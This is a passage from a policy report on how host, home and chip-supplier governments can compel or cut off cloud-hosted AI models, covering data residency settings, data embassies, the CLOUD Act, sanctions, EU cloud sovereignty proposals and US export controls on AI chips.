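China's control over a chatbot depends on who develops and hosts the model as well as where the data is stored. Chinese companies operate Amazon's cloud regions in China, and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there, so the Shanghai branch would probably use a Chinese model on servers run by a Chinese company. Chinese authorities could then give orders to the developer and the host as well as the branch. In the bank's European set-up, by contrast, the developer and the host's parent company are both American.

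### What a "European" setting keeps in Europe

Developers and cloud hosts sell residency as a setting. Storage and inference are separate promises, and a customer can get one without the other.

OpenAI lets customers who use its models through its programming interface (API) store data in ten regions. It offers processing within the region only in the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. In the other seven, including Britain, Japan and India, it may process prompts elsewhere even though the stored copy stays in the region. In-region processing has spread since 2025, when VentureBeat's *OpenAI now lets enterprises choose where to host their data* reported that it was available only in the United States.

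Anthropic's own API gives a European bank less choice. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, a customer can restrict inference to the United States for 10% more or let it run anywhere. Data can be stored only in the United States. The bank has to go through a cloud company to have its data processed in Europe. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists Europe as available through Amazon and Google, and as "coming soon" through Microsoft.

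The cloud companies also let requests move between countries within a region. According to AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference*, if a bank picks Ireland on Amazon Bedrock and turns on EU-wide routing, its prompts may be processed in another member state, and any abuse-detection copies stay in that state. Microsoft keeps its abuse-monitoring data in the geography the customer chose, even if processing happens elsewhere. AWS also sells worldwide routing, which removes the EU limit, at a discount of about 10%.

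| Service and setting | Where the model runs | Where prompts and answers stay, if the service keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, Europe | European Economic Area or Switzerland | The same area |
| OpenAI's API, Britain | Possibly outside Britain | Britain, with temporary copies possible elsewhere |
| Anthropic's own API | United States or anywhere | United States |
| Amazon Bedrock, EU-wide routing | Any of the EU regions AWS uses for routing | The chosen region, but abuse-detection copies where the request ran |
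| Microsoft, EU data zone | Any EU member state | The geography the customer chose |

Even the strictest of these settings allows some data to leave the region. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* guarantees only that the graphics chips running the model are in the region. Ordinary processors elsewhere may extract text from an uploaded PDF or route the request, and logins, billing details and logs without content may also leave. If an employee connects an outside app, that app's terms govern where its copy of the data goes.

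Data residency can also leave a regulator with fewer records to examine. To use any OpenAI API region outside the United States, a customer needs OpenAI's approval for modified abuse monitoring controls. The two standard controls exclude the text of prompts and answers from the abuse logs, with exceptions for some images and files. They also make the customer responsible for its users' conduct. In Europe, customers may instead use newer options that retain some or all of the text. A British regulator could therefore find that a local company's data is "in Britain" while the model runs abroad and the abuse logs contain almost no conversation text. This protects customers' privacy but makes failures harder to investigate.

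### What a regulator gains from a local server

With the right legal order, Irish authorities can enter the data centre that runs the bank's chatbot, copy disks and cut the power. European privacy authorities can also inspect equipment, ban a use of personal data or suspend transfers abroad. But where the server is doesn't determine which privacy authority leads. For a bank with its head office in Paris, the French authority normally leads, and it would ask its Irish counterpart to deal with the machines.

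Seizing a server is a poor way to inspect a model. AWS holds a copy of the weights for models on Bedrock, so investigators might obtain one if AWS decrypted it. But they couldn't tell how the model behaves by reading the weights. They would have to run it and send it prompts, which is easier to do over the internet. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model through its API or other technical means, including its source code, even if the model is outside Europe. Local logs, where they exist, would help investigators more than local weights. Local authorities aren't necessarily the only ones with access to data stored in their country, since the US CLOUD Act can require an American cloud company to hand over data it stores in Ireland.

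Cutting the power to a data centre stops only the copies of the model running there. If the bank uses EU-wide routing, its next request may go to a data centre in another member state. An order against the cloud company could cover all its servers, but that depends on the authorities' power over the company. If the bank used Anthropic's own API, with inference in the United States, there would be no server in Ireland to shut down.

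The developer also decides which models a region gets. In the UAE, OpenAI offers only GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna in ChatGPT with local inference, although European API customers can use the newer GPT-6.1 Sol. If one of the older models had a dangerous flaw, the UAE could order local operators to stop using it, but having the servers would not let the country fix the model.

A better argument for local servers is that they give a government financial leverage over the cloud host. A company that has spent billions on data centres in a country has property there that a court can seize and business there that it could lose, so it may obey a safety order even when the order concerns a model whose weights are abroad. The government's leverage over the developer is only indirect.

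Stanford HAI also accepts that strict localisation may strengthen regulators, but warns that it can create national security vulnerabilities. Some of these are physical, and Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* describes drone strikes on Amazon data centres in West Asia in March 2026, after which airports halted operations and a stock market shut.

### Servers that the host country agrees not to touch

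Fear of losing data in this way has revived interest in "data embassies", which are data centres in one country that another country controls under a special legal arrangement. The arrangement is meant to put the data beyond the reach of the host country's courts and warrants. An ordinary back-up abroad remains subject to them, according to an analyst at the research firm Gartner cited in *Data embassies and sovereign dispersion* (Allan, 2026).

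Estonia, which had suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, signed the first such treaty with Luxembourg in June 2017. It planned to back up ten datasets there, including its population and land registries. The centre can also run critical services, according to e-Estonia, the country's showcase for its digital services.

Luxembourg's bill to approve the treaty, Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du Agreement between the Grand Duchy of* (2017), includes the treaty's text. Luxembourg officials need Estonia's approval to enter the premises, though approval is presumed in a fire or similar emergency. Estonia's equipment is immune from legal process, and its data is exempt from search and seizure. Either country can end the arrangement with 24 months' notice, after which Luxembourg may hand the data only to Estonia's representative. If no representative can be identified,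 as might happen if another state had occupied Estonia, Luxembourg must protect the data.

The treaty mainly removes Luxembourg's power to enforce rules inside the room. It has no clause applying Estonian law there, though people often describe the arrangement that way. The centre's legal status is also disputed. The legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa writes that the treaty gives the centre diplomatic status, in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model*, 2026). Luxembourg's explanatory note says that the centre isn't legally an embassy and that the Vienna Convention, the main treaty on diplomatic relations, doesn't apply. According to Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, Estonia wanted a separate treaty because it didn't want to be the first to test in court whether the convention covered a data centre.

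Saudi Arabia proposed something much broader in April 2025. Its draft Global AI Hub Law would create three kinds of hub, which Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* sets out:

- A private hub would be for a foreign government's own use, with immunities set by treaty.
- An extended hub would let a foreign operator host data and services under foreign law. It would also need a treaty, and the foreign government would have to guarantee that the operator complied.
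- A virtual hub would let a service provider place a customer's content under the law and courts of the customer's home country.

Foreign courts could issue binding orders about content in a virtual hub, and Saudi authorities would help enforce them, according to *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) by CMS, another international law firm. If the French bank ran an open-weight model in the hub, the AI Act would cover the bank anyway, but Saudi authorities would also help carry out a French court's order.

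Saudi Arabia would keep considerable power over the hubs. It could act against content in a virtual hub that it reasonably considered harmful to itself or another state, and its Council of Ministers could end any hub arrangement to protect national security. After an arrangement ended, the law's protections would continue for at least 120 days so customers could move their data, compared with 24 months for Estonia.

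The Saudi proposal was not in force as of the latest available reports. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* describes it as an unenacted draft that, despite its title, doesn't regulate AI systems. Internet Policy Review still called it a draft in late August 2026. Bahrain, by contrast, has had a data embassy law since 2018.

Ansari found that none of the twenty mechanisms he studied for governing models in use was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Immunity could make this safety problem worse. If such a state ran a dangerous model in a private hub, the host country might have given up its right to enter and switch off the machines. It would then have to end the agreement or cut the hub's connections from outside.

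A data embassy doesn't make its owner independent of foreign suppliers either. According to Internet Policy Review, Microsoft helped test Estonia's project, and Saudi Arabia's plans rely on deals with Nvidia, Google and Oracle. A treaty between the guest and host countries can keep the host's police out of the server room, but it doesn't bind the United States, which can still give orders to those companies.

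## What can the cloud host's home government compel?

Because AWS is an American company, the US government can give it orders about the servers in Ireland that run the French bank's chatbot. It can use a warrant to make AWS hand over data and sanctions to make AWS stop serving a customer, though Congress did not have AI models in mind when it created these powers.

### A warrant for emails in Dublin

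In 2013 US investigators who believed that someone was using a Microsoft email account for drug trafficking served a warrant on Microsoft at its headquarters in Washington state. Microsoft found that the account's contents were on servers in Dublin. *Justices officially declare Microsoft email case moot* (Howe, 2018) describes the company's argument that it did not have to turn over the emails because they were in Ireland and US law does not apply overseas. The government replied that Microsoft could fetch the emails from a computer in the United States, so the disclosure would happen there.

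A magistrate judge and a district judge both sided with the government, but a federal appeals court reversed them in 2016. It held that the existing law on stored communications did not authorise a warrant for emails abroad, according to Midpage's summary of the litigation, *United States v. Microsoft Corp.* For a while, then, a customer could put data beyond the reach of an American warrant by having an American company store it in Ireland.

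The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018. In March Congress passed the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act), and the government obtained a new warrant under it for the same emails. In April the justices declared the original dispute moot without deciding it.

### Possession, custody or control

Under the CLOUD Act, quoted in the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018), a provider must disclose communications and customer records within its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States. US courts generally find control where a company has a legal right to obtain the data, and some also accept a practical ability to do so. AWS would therefore struggle to argue that it lacks control over data on its own group's servers in Ireland.

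Under the Act, officials generally need a warrant to read the content of messages. A judge grants one only if there is probable cause to believe that the data contains evidence of a crime. The Act also applies to foreign providers that do enough business in the United States to come under its courts' jurisdiction, so a provider isn't necessarily exempt just because it is European-owned.

If fraudsters tricked the bank's chatbot, a US prosecutor investigating them could use a warrant to demand whatever prompts and answers AWS has kept, which for Claude Fable 5.2 means up to 30 days of conversations. The warrant would not require AWS to look for other incidents or to tell a safety regulator about them. **The CLOUD Act compels disclosure of data**, but it gives the US government no power to make a host change a model, withdraw it or switch it off.

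The Act gives a provider 14 days to ask a court to cancel or narrow an order if the provider reasonably believes that the customer is not American and doesn't live in the United States, and that disclosure would risk breaking the law of a "qualifying" foreign country. The judge then weighs, among other things, the interests of both countries, the importance of the data and whether investigators could get it another way.

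A country qualifies only if it has an executive agreement with the United States and gives providers similar rights to object. Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. The EU opened negotiations in 2019. Where no agreement covers the customer's country, the provider can still argue that the warrant is too broad, or appeal to comity, the principle that courts should respect other countries' laws. Comity is a weaker defence, because American judges have often ordered disclosure even when foreign law forbade it.

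Executive agreements also help the other country's police. British investigators can send an order about a serious crime directly to an American host, without asking the US Justice Department to obtain the data for them, as long as they aren't targeting Americans or people in the United States. The EU's 2023 regulation on electronic evidence adopts the same principle, letting an authority in one member state order a cloud provider to produce data wherever the data is. European governments that object to the CLOUD Act therefore object more to the US having this power than to the power itself.

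### What the companies told the French parliament

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, then Microsoft France's legal director, who was under oath, whether he could guarantee that US authorities would never receive French citizens' data without the French authorities' agreement. The question concerned data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, which buys services for schools, town halls and other public bodies. heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that he could not. "If we are compelled, we provide the data," he said, as translated in ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act*. He also told the senators that no European company had been affected in recent years, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*.

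Eleven months later an inquiry in the National Assembly, the lower house, put similar questions to Microsoft, Google and AWS. According to the transcript, Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), Microsoft France's president, Corine de Bilbao, testified that Microsoft had never disclosed data from a European public administration to US authorities, and that there had been one case involving a private company in the previous three years. AWS's representative said that it had never given the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States.

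The deputies pressed for an answer on whether a company that had lost every appeal would be legally required to hand over the data. Google's representative answered that it cooperates with judges in every country where it operates. De Bilbao offered to send a written answer. Arnaud David of AWS called the question hypothetical and argued that a company can't hand over data it has no technical way to read. The rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, concluded from the lack of a plain "no" that the answer was yes, which seems right as a matter of US law.

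David's technical argument has some merit. If a customer encrypts its files and keeps the keys, AWS can hand over only scrambled data. The argument is weaker for an AI service, because a model normally has to process a prompt in readable form. A host that can read conversations to catch misuse, as AWS can with Claude Fable 5.2, can't tell a judge that it is unable to read them, and a foreign government can demand the records used for monitoring.

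The companies' figures on government requests are hard to check. A separate law, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, lets US intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications through American providers without a warrant for each person, and the orders are secret. Google's representative told the deputies that the company may publish only ranges, such as 0 to 500 requests. The inquiry's chair, Philippe Latombe, questioned how other companies could report exact figures.

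### Sanctions can cut off a customer

Sanctions can shut down a chatbot, whereas a warrant served on its host leaves it running. American companies generally may not provide services to anyone on the US government's main sanctions list without a licence. Wilful violations can lead to prison, so companies have good reason to be overcautious.

In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against officials of the International Criminal Court over its investigations of the United States and its allies, and the US government sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the official's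 disconnection.

Both accounts could be partly true, since the court could have remained a customer while one of its officials lost his account. The public record doesn't settle who made that decision. De Bilbao told the National Assembly under oath that Microsoft had not cut the court's services, but she didn't explain what happened to the prosecutor's account. The court has since chosen to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company that the German government owns.

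Google's testimony is better evidence of what sanctions do. Latombe asked whether Google would refuse to let Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court who is also under US sanctions, open a Gmail account, even for private use. Google's representative confirmed that it would. A US order can therefore stop an American company from serving a French citizen in Europe who is doing a job that France supports.

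Governments other than the host's own can have this effect too. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's state oil company Rosneft holds about 49%. A few days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft had cut it off from its own data and from services it had paid for, although neither American nor Indian law required this. Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them and said it was talking with the EU about continuing them. The court then closed the case without deciding who was right. When Latombe asked about an Indian company in 2026, evidently Nayara, de Bilbao said she had no information because India was outside her area.

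Microsoft is American, but it has subsidiaries and does a lot of business in the EU, so it can't ignore EU sanctions. It also does business in India, so Nayara could turn to a local court.

Nobody in these disputes lost access to an AI model, but a host could cut off a model the same way it cuts off an email account. If the US government sanctioned the French bank, AWS would have to stop serving it, and the bank would lose its chatbot along with its other AWS services. Sanctions can therefore cut off a customer quickly, but they are poorly suited to stopping a dangerous model, because every other customer could keep using it. Sanctions against a foreign developer might do more, since American hosts would probably have to stop selling its models. When the US government blocked Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, cloud hosts withdrew the model because Anthropic asked them to.

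### Can a host promise to stay on?

The American hosts told the deputies that a mass cut-off was very unlikely. De Bilbao said that Microsoft was expanding its European data centres by 40% by 2027 and that using a kill switch would be commercial suicide. She is probably right about the incentives, but a company can't always refuse to obey its own government.

The companies also offered technical and contractual protection. In January 2026 AWS opened a "European Sovereign Cloud", designed to keep running if Europe lost its connection to the rest of the world. Its first data centres are in Germany, and it has European staff and a copy of the source code. AWS promises 12 months' notice before it ends any of these services. But Amazon still owns it. Most US sanctions don't directly bind a subsidiary incorporated in Europe, though they do bind its American parent and any American employees. Nobody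 knows whether the subsidiary would keep serving a customer against its parent's wishes.

Google and Microsoft sell versions of their clouds that run in a customer's own building with no connection to the provider, and both can include AI models. This protects the customer better against a foreign order because there is no remote connection to cut. But the developer can't intervene remotely, as with an open-weight model on the bank's own machines, so the bank takes on much more of the responsibility for keeping the model safe.

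### Europe's replies

Three companies from outside the EU control more than 70% of the European cloud market, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), and European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. The Commission's two main concerns are foreign laws that require access to data and foreign decisions that interrupt a service. The EU and France have tried several remedies, some based on where the data or servers are and others on who owns the host.

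| Reply | What it tests | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data Act, Article 32 | Location of the data | Law, applying since September 2025 |
| France's SecNumCloud | Location and ownership | In use |
| Commission's cloud sovereignty framework | Both, among other criteria | In use for the Commission's own buying |
| Cloud and AI Development Act, level 1 | Mainly location | Proposal |
| The same, level 2 | Location, plus safeguards against a foreign owner | Proposal |
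| The same, level 3 | Location and ownership, with exceptions for approved countries | Proposal |
| The same, level 4 | Location, ownership and control of the software | Proposal |

Article 32 of the EU Data Act requires cloud hosts, whether American or European, to take measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU where that would conflict with EU law or a member state's law. The GDPR has separate rules for sending personal data abroad. If no international agreement applies, a host may obey a foreign order only under certain conditions. For example, the foreign legal system must require the order to be specific and proportionate, and a court there must be able to review the host's objection. Article 32 gives AWS a reason to resist a US warrant but doesn't cancel the warrant, so AWS could have to break either US or European law. Article 32 also doesn't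 stop a host from cutting off a customer to comply with sanctions, because the host can do that without handing over any data.

SecNumCloud is a security qualification from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency. It requires the host to keep data in the EU and limits shareholders from outside the EU to 24% each and 39% together. Google's representative told the National Assembly that this rules Google out because of its nationality and ownership, and that Google therefore no longer expects to sell directly to customers with sensitive data.

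Google still sells its technology through S3NS, a company that the French defence group Thales controls. ANSSI qualified S3NS's cloud, which is built on Google's software, in December 2025. Google has an observer's seat with no vote or veto. Orange and Capgemini, two large French companies, set up a similar venture with Microsoft's technology, called Bleu, which was still waiting for qualification in May 2026. A US warrant served on Google shouldn't reach S3NS's data, because Google doesn't control it. But S3NS still needs Google's software. If Google had to stop sending updates, the service would probably keep running for some time but gradually become less secure. ANSSI requires a plan for losing access to the technology, though Google's representative admitted that moving away would be very complex.

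The Commission took a broader approach when it bought cloud services for EU institutions. Its cloud sovereignty framework of October 2025 grades bidders from 0 to 4 on eight objectives, including supply chain, environmental sustainability and exposure to foreign law. According to Google's representative, the Commission has chosen a consortium that includes S3NS for some sensitive work.

### The June 2026 package

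On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed turning these ideas into EU law. The Cloud and AI Development Act, the part of its technology sovereignty package that matters most for cloud hosts, would create four "Union assurance levels". The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) lists the criteria.

An American company's Irish subsidiary could reach level 1, which requires a provider to be established in the EU and to keep its infrastructure and customers' data there. If a provider is under foreign control, its home country also must not require it to report software vulnerabilities to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. This condition seems aimed at China, which has such a rule.

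Level 2 addresses the problems of Microsoft in Dublin and the court in The Hague. A foreign-owned host may qualify if it shows that it has prevented foreign access to customers' data and foreign disruption of the service. It must also show that its owner can't oblige it to apply foreign sanctions, unless EU or national law accepts them. This would be hard to prove, because an auditor can check who holds the passwords and where the staff live, but can't easily establish what a subsidiary would do if its parent company faced prosecution in Washington.

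Level 3 bars foreign control unless the Commission has approved the foreign country. To be approved, a country must, among other things, keep its market open to European cloud services. Level 4 has no such exception and, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), also requires the host to keep effective control of all its software components and show that nobody in a foreign country controls their design or maintenance. S3NS would probably fail these requirements because it uses Google software.

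The annexes borrow their definition of software from another EU law, which defines it as computer code, and it is unclear whether an AI model's weights count. If they do, a sovereign cloud at level 4 could hardly offer American models such as Claude or GPT. If they don't, it could offer a model that only an American company knows how to retrain. The annexes exclude hardware altogether, so a host could reach level 4 with Nvidia chips.

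The proposal would affect public buyers most. Within a year of it entering into force, governments would have to identify public activities that help preserve public order and choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each. Other public bodies would use level 1. Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* notes that a host doesn't need a level to operate in the EU, so the French bank could ignore these requirements if it is a private company.

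Critics disagree about whether the proposal does too much or too little. Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, presents the view of a technology industry association whose members include Google. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion (2026) and co-author Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future expect the proposal to preserve the status quo and object, among other things, to its "public order" threshold. Both criticisms could be right if the upper levels exclude American companies completely but governments choose those levels for few contracts.

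None of it is law yet. On 11 November, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that lawmakers were still pushing to reduce dependence on foreign clouds. A week later, European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed the Act as a proposal. Parliament and the member states have to agree on a text, which would apply a year after entering into force, so public bodies are unlikely to have to follow it before 2028.

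Even then, the levels would measure independence and security, so a host could reach the top level while running a model with a dangerous flaw. Stanford FSI similarly found that arguments about AI sovereignty in many countries focus on dependence, and that shared dangers such as large cyberattacks or rogue AI agents have not been central.

### Could governments regulate AI through the cloud?

Some researchers want governments to give cloud hosts their own safety duties. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, proposes that hosts act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. Ansari summarises the hosts' four proposed jobs as securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing the rules. A host might check who is renting thousands of chips, record how much computing power they use, and cut off a customer that breaks the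 law.

The attraction is that there are few large hosts and they already have the means. A host can also learn something useful without reading a customer's data. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and uses them at 40% of their capacity. In a day they perform

$$20{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 86{,}400 \approx 6.9 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. After about 145 days the customer would pass 10^26, the threshold in California's SB 53. The host could estimate this from its own billing records and ask whether the customer was training a frontier model.

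Deployed models are harder to supervise this way. The bank's chatbot sends many small requests, often from software rather than a person, and a host can tell almost nothing from their volume about whether they are dangerous. Ansari thinks the argument for using hosts as intermediaries applies to deployment as well as training, but that nobody has worked out how identity checks and records would work in deployment. To detect misuse, a host usually has to look at what people ask, which intrudes on privacy far more than counting chips does.

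Customers can also avoid the host by running an open-weight model themselves, and Ansari cites research arguing that capable open-weight models make control through cloud companies partly obsolete. A developer could split its work between several hosts so that no host sees all of it. It could also train the model less and let it do more computing when it answers. In Ansari's example, a capability that normally takes 10^26 training operations might take only 10^24 this way, which would leave the training run far below the threshold.

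If Washington required American hosts to identify foreign customers and report on them, European governments would have another reason to prefer hosts that Washington can't compel. A rule meant to have cloud hosts check for safety risks could then drive some of the riskiest customers to hosts the rule doesn't cover.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Little of the proposal has become law. The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement in January 2025. None of the compute thresholds in Ansari's September 2026 survey, including the EU AI Act's, attaches a duty to running a model.

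European financial regulators have gone further, but their aim is to keep banks running when technology fails. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets them directly oversee technology suppliers that banks depend on. The suppliers they designated in November 2025 include AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The regulators can inspect these companies and recommend changes. If a host ignored a recommendation, the French bank's supervisor could, as a last resort, make the bank stop using that host. The regulators look at outages and security rather than at whether a chatbot gives harmful answers.

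## What can the chip supplier's government demand?

If the French bank's chatbot runs on Nvidia chips, they were probably made in Taiwan, and AWS now owns them and keeps them in Ireland. US export law can still apply to them because Nvidia designed them with American technology. That law gives the US government a lot of influence over where companies can build AI data centres, but much less over a model already running in one.

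### How US export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which products need an export licence. A seller checks its product against a control list, then considers the destination, the buyer and the intended use, any of which can make a licence necessary. BIS judges some applications case by case and normally refuses others under a "presumption of denial". Nvidia doesn't currently need a licence to sell its best chips to AWS for the bank's chatbot in Ireland.

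The controls still apply to a chip after its first sale. If AWS shipped its Irish chips to a Malaysian company, that would be a re-export, and AWS might need a licence even though the chips were never in the United States. Selling them to another company in Ireland would be an "in-country transfer", which can also require a licence.

Chips made in Taiwan can come under US law through the foreign direct product rule. According to the US law firm Holland & Knight (2024), the rule covers a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product or has a major component that is. The item must also be going to a destination, use or user that the rule names. Most advanced chip factories depend on American equipment or design software, so the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can regulate many chips that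 no American company designed or made.

An export can also happen inside the United States. If Nvidia shows controlled design files to a Chinese engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to China, called a "deemed export". Merely using a chip normally doesn't count as one. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also focused on nationality in a directive on AI models, which covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

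BIS can require a licence for a particular product by writing to a single company, without publishing a new rule. Nvidia received such a letter about its A100 and H100 chips in August 2022. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the published limits. The company said it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion as a result. As with sanctions, a wilful violation can lead to prison, in this case for up to 20 years.

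### What a licence can require of a foreign data centre

A government that controls chip exports can attach conditions to its approval of a sale. In October 2024 BIS created a way to approve foreign data centres in advance, so American suppliers could ship to them without a separate licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country would have to assure the US government that the technology would be "safe and secure". Here "safe" meant protected from theft and diversion, and did not refer to what a model might say to a customer.

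The most detailed public list of conditions is in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January. It lets BIS consider sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip but not the company's best, instead of presuming denial. Some conditions are commercial. For example, exports to China of a given chip may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers, measured by processing power. Others concern the data centre:

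- The buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens customers, so that military users and others on US blacklists can't use the chips remotely.
- The seller must give BIS a list of intended remote customers that are in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran, or that have a parent company there.
- A buyer that rents out the chips must not pass on the weights of a model trained on them to any user the licence doesn't name, unless BIS agrees.

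An independent American laboratory also has to test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the United States.

The condition about weights is unusual because it concerns a model that might not exist until years after the sale. But it controls only who may receive the model. A Chinese company could use licensed H200s to train a model with no safeguards and still meet this condition, provided it gave the weights only to permitted recipients. Enforcement would also be hard, since weights are easy to copy and BIS has no enforcement powers in China. BIS's most practical response to a breach would be to refuse the next licence.

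### The Gulf agreements

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia want to become centres for AI and have needed licences for advanced chips since 2023. The US government worried that the chips, or access to them, would end up with Chinese companies.

Microsoft's partnership with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, was an early attempt to address this worry by contract. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the two companies signed a binding agreement on security and responsible use, developed in consultation with both governments. G42 had also promised to remove Chinese equipment. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters that the agreement required G42 to know its customers and that Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London. So the US government got its assurances partly through an American company, which could enforce them without relying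 on UAE courts.

In May 2025 President Trump and the UAE's president, Mohamed bin Zayed, announced a much larger plan, for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to align its national security rules with American ones and to protect US technology from diversion. It also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, which suggests that a chip supplier's government can ask for investment at home as well as security commitments.

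Chip deliveries lagged behind the announcements. Microsoft said in November 2025 that the Biden administration had licensed it to ship the equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips to the UAE, and that the Trump administration had approved the equivalent of 60,400 more in September. These licences covered Microsoft's own data centres, which run models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Later in November, the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

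The department didn't publish those requirements. They may well go further than the conditions for China, but the stated purpose was to protect the chips, so "reporting" probably doesn't include a duty to tell anyone when a chatbot harms a customer.

### The rule that replaced the AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a BIS rule that set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The rule also added a control on the weights of certain advanced models, but not open-weight ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but left it in the regulations for another eighteen months.

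The replacement, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally withdraws the diffusion rule and adds two main controls, one on renting chips to Chinese companies and one on sales to five countries. It also removes the export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

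Chinese companies could avoid the old restrictions by renting advanced chips. They needed a licence to buy them, even through an overseas subsidiary, as American guidance confirmed in June 2026. *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reports that lawyers saw the guidance as more a clarification than a new restriction. But the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley, 2026) explains that a data centre could therefore rent chips to a customer in a country where shipping them would have required a licence.

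The new rule doesn't declare remote access to be an export. Instead, it requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 15,832. The number of H200s needed to reach the threshold is

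$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758$$

This is small compared with the clusters that train frontier models, but large for running such a model. A server with eight H200s can hold a big open-weight model, so 758 chips could run more than 90 copies. A company can't avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several buildings that are networked to operate as a whole. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos or products to show users.

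The rule also applies to chips that a data centre already has. If the operator starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after buying the chips, it needs a licence for the change of use. An operator that was already doing so must get one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "contestable". The public can comment on the rule until January.

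Chip controls can therefore affect a running model. For example, the Chinese company Alibaba might rent 2,000 H200s from a Singaporean operator to offer its Qwen models across south-east Asia. If BIS refused a licence, the operator would have to choose between Alibaba's business and its own future supply of American chips. It might well end the contract, and Alibaba would then have to move or close the service. BIS would have refused the licence because Alibaba has its headquarters in China, regardless of how safe the model was. If the French bank ran a Qwen model on servers it rented in Ireland, the rule probably wouldn't apply, because the computing power would be for the bank.

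The second control requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. A Brazilian cloud company now needs a US licence to get Nvidia's best chips, while AWS can install the same chips in São Paulo without one. This makes it harder for Brazil to reduce its dependence on American hosts. BIS also puts pressure on governments by warning that it may restrict imports or tighten chip controls for countries that tolerate evasion.

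The Remote Access Security Act, which the US House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give BIS explicit power to control remote access to chips. Without such a law, BIS has to rely on its control over the supply and transfer of chips, which gives it less leverage over a data centre that already has all the chips it needs.

### What can Nvidia do to a chip it has already sold?

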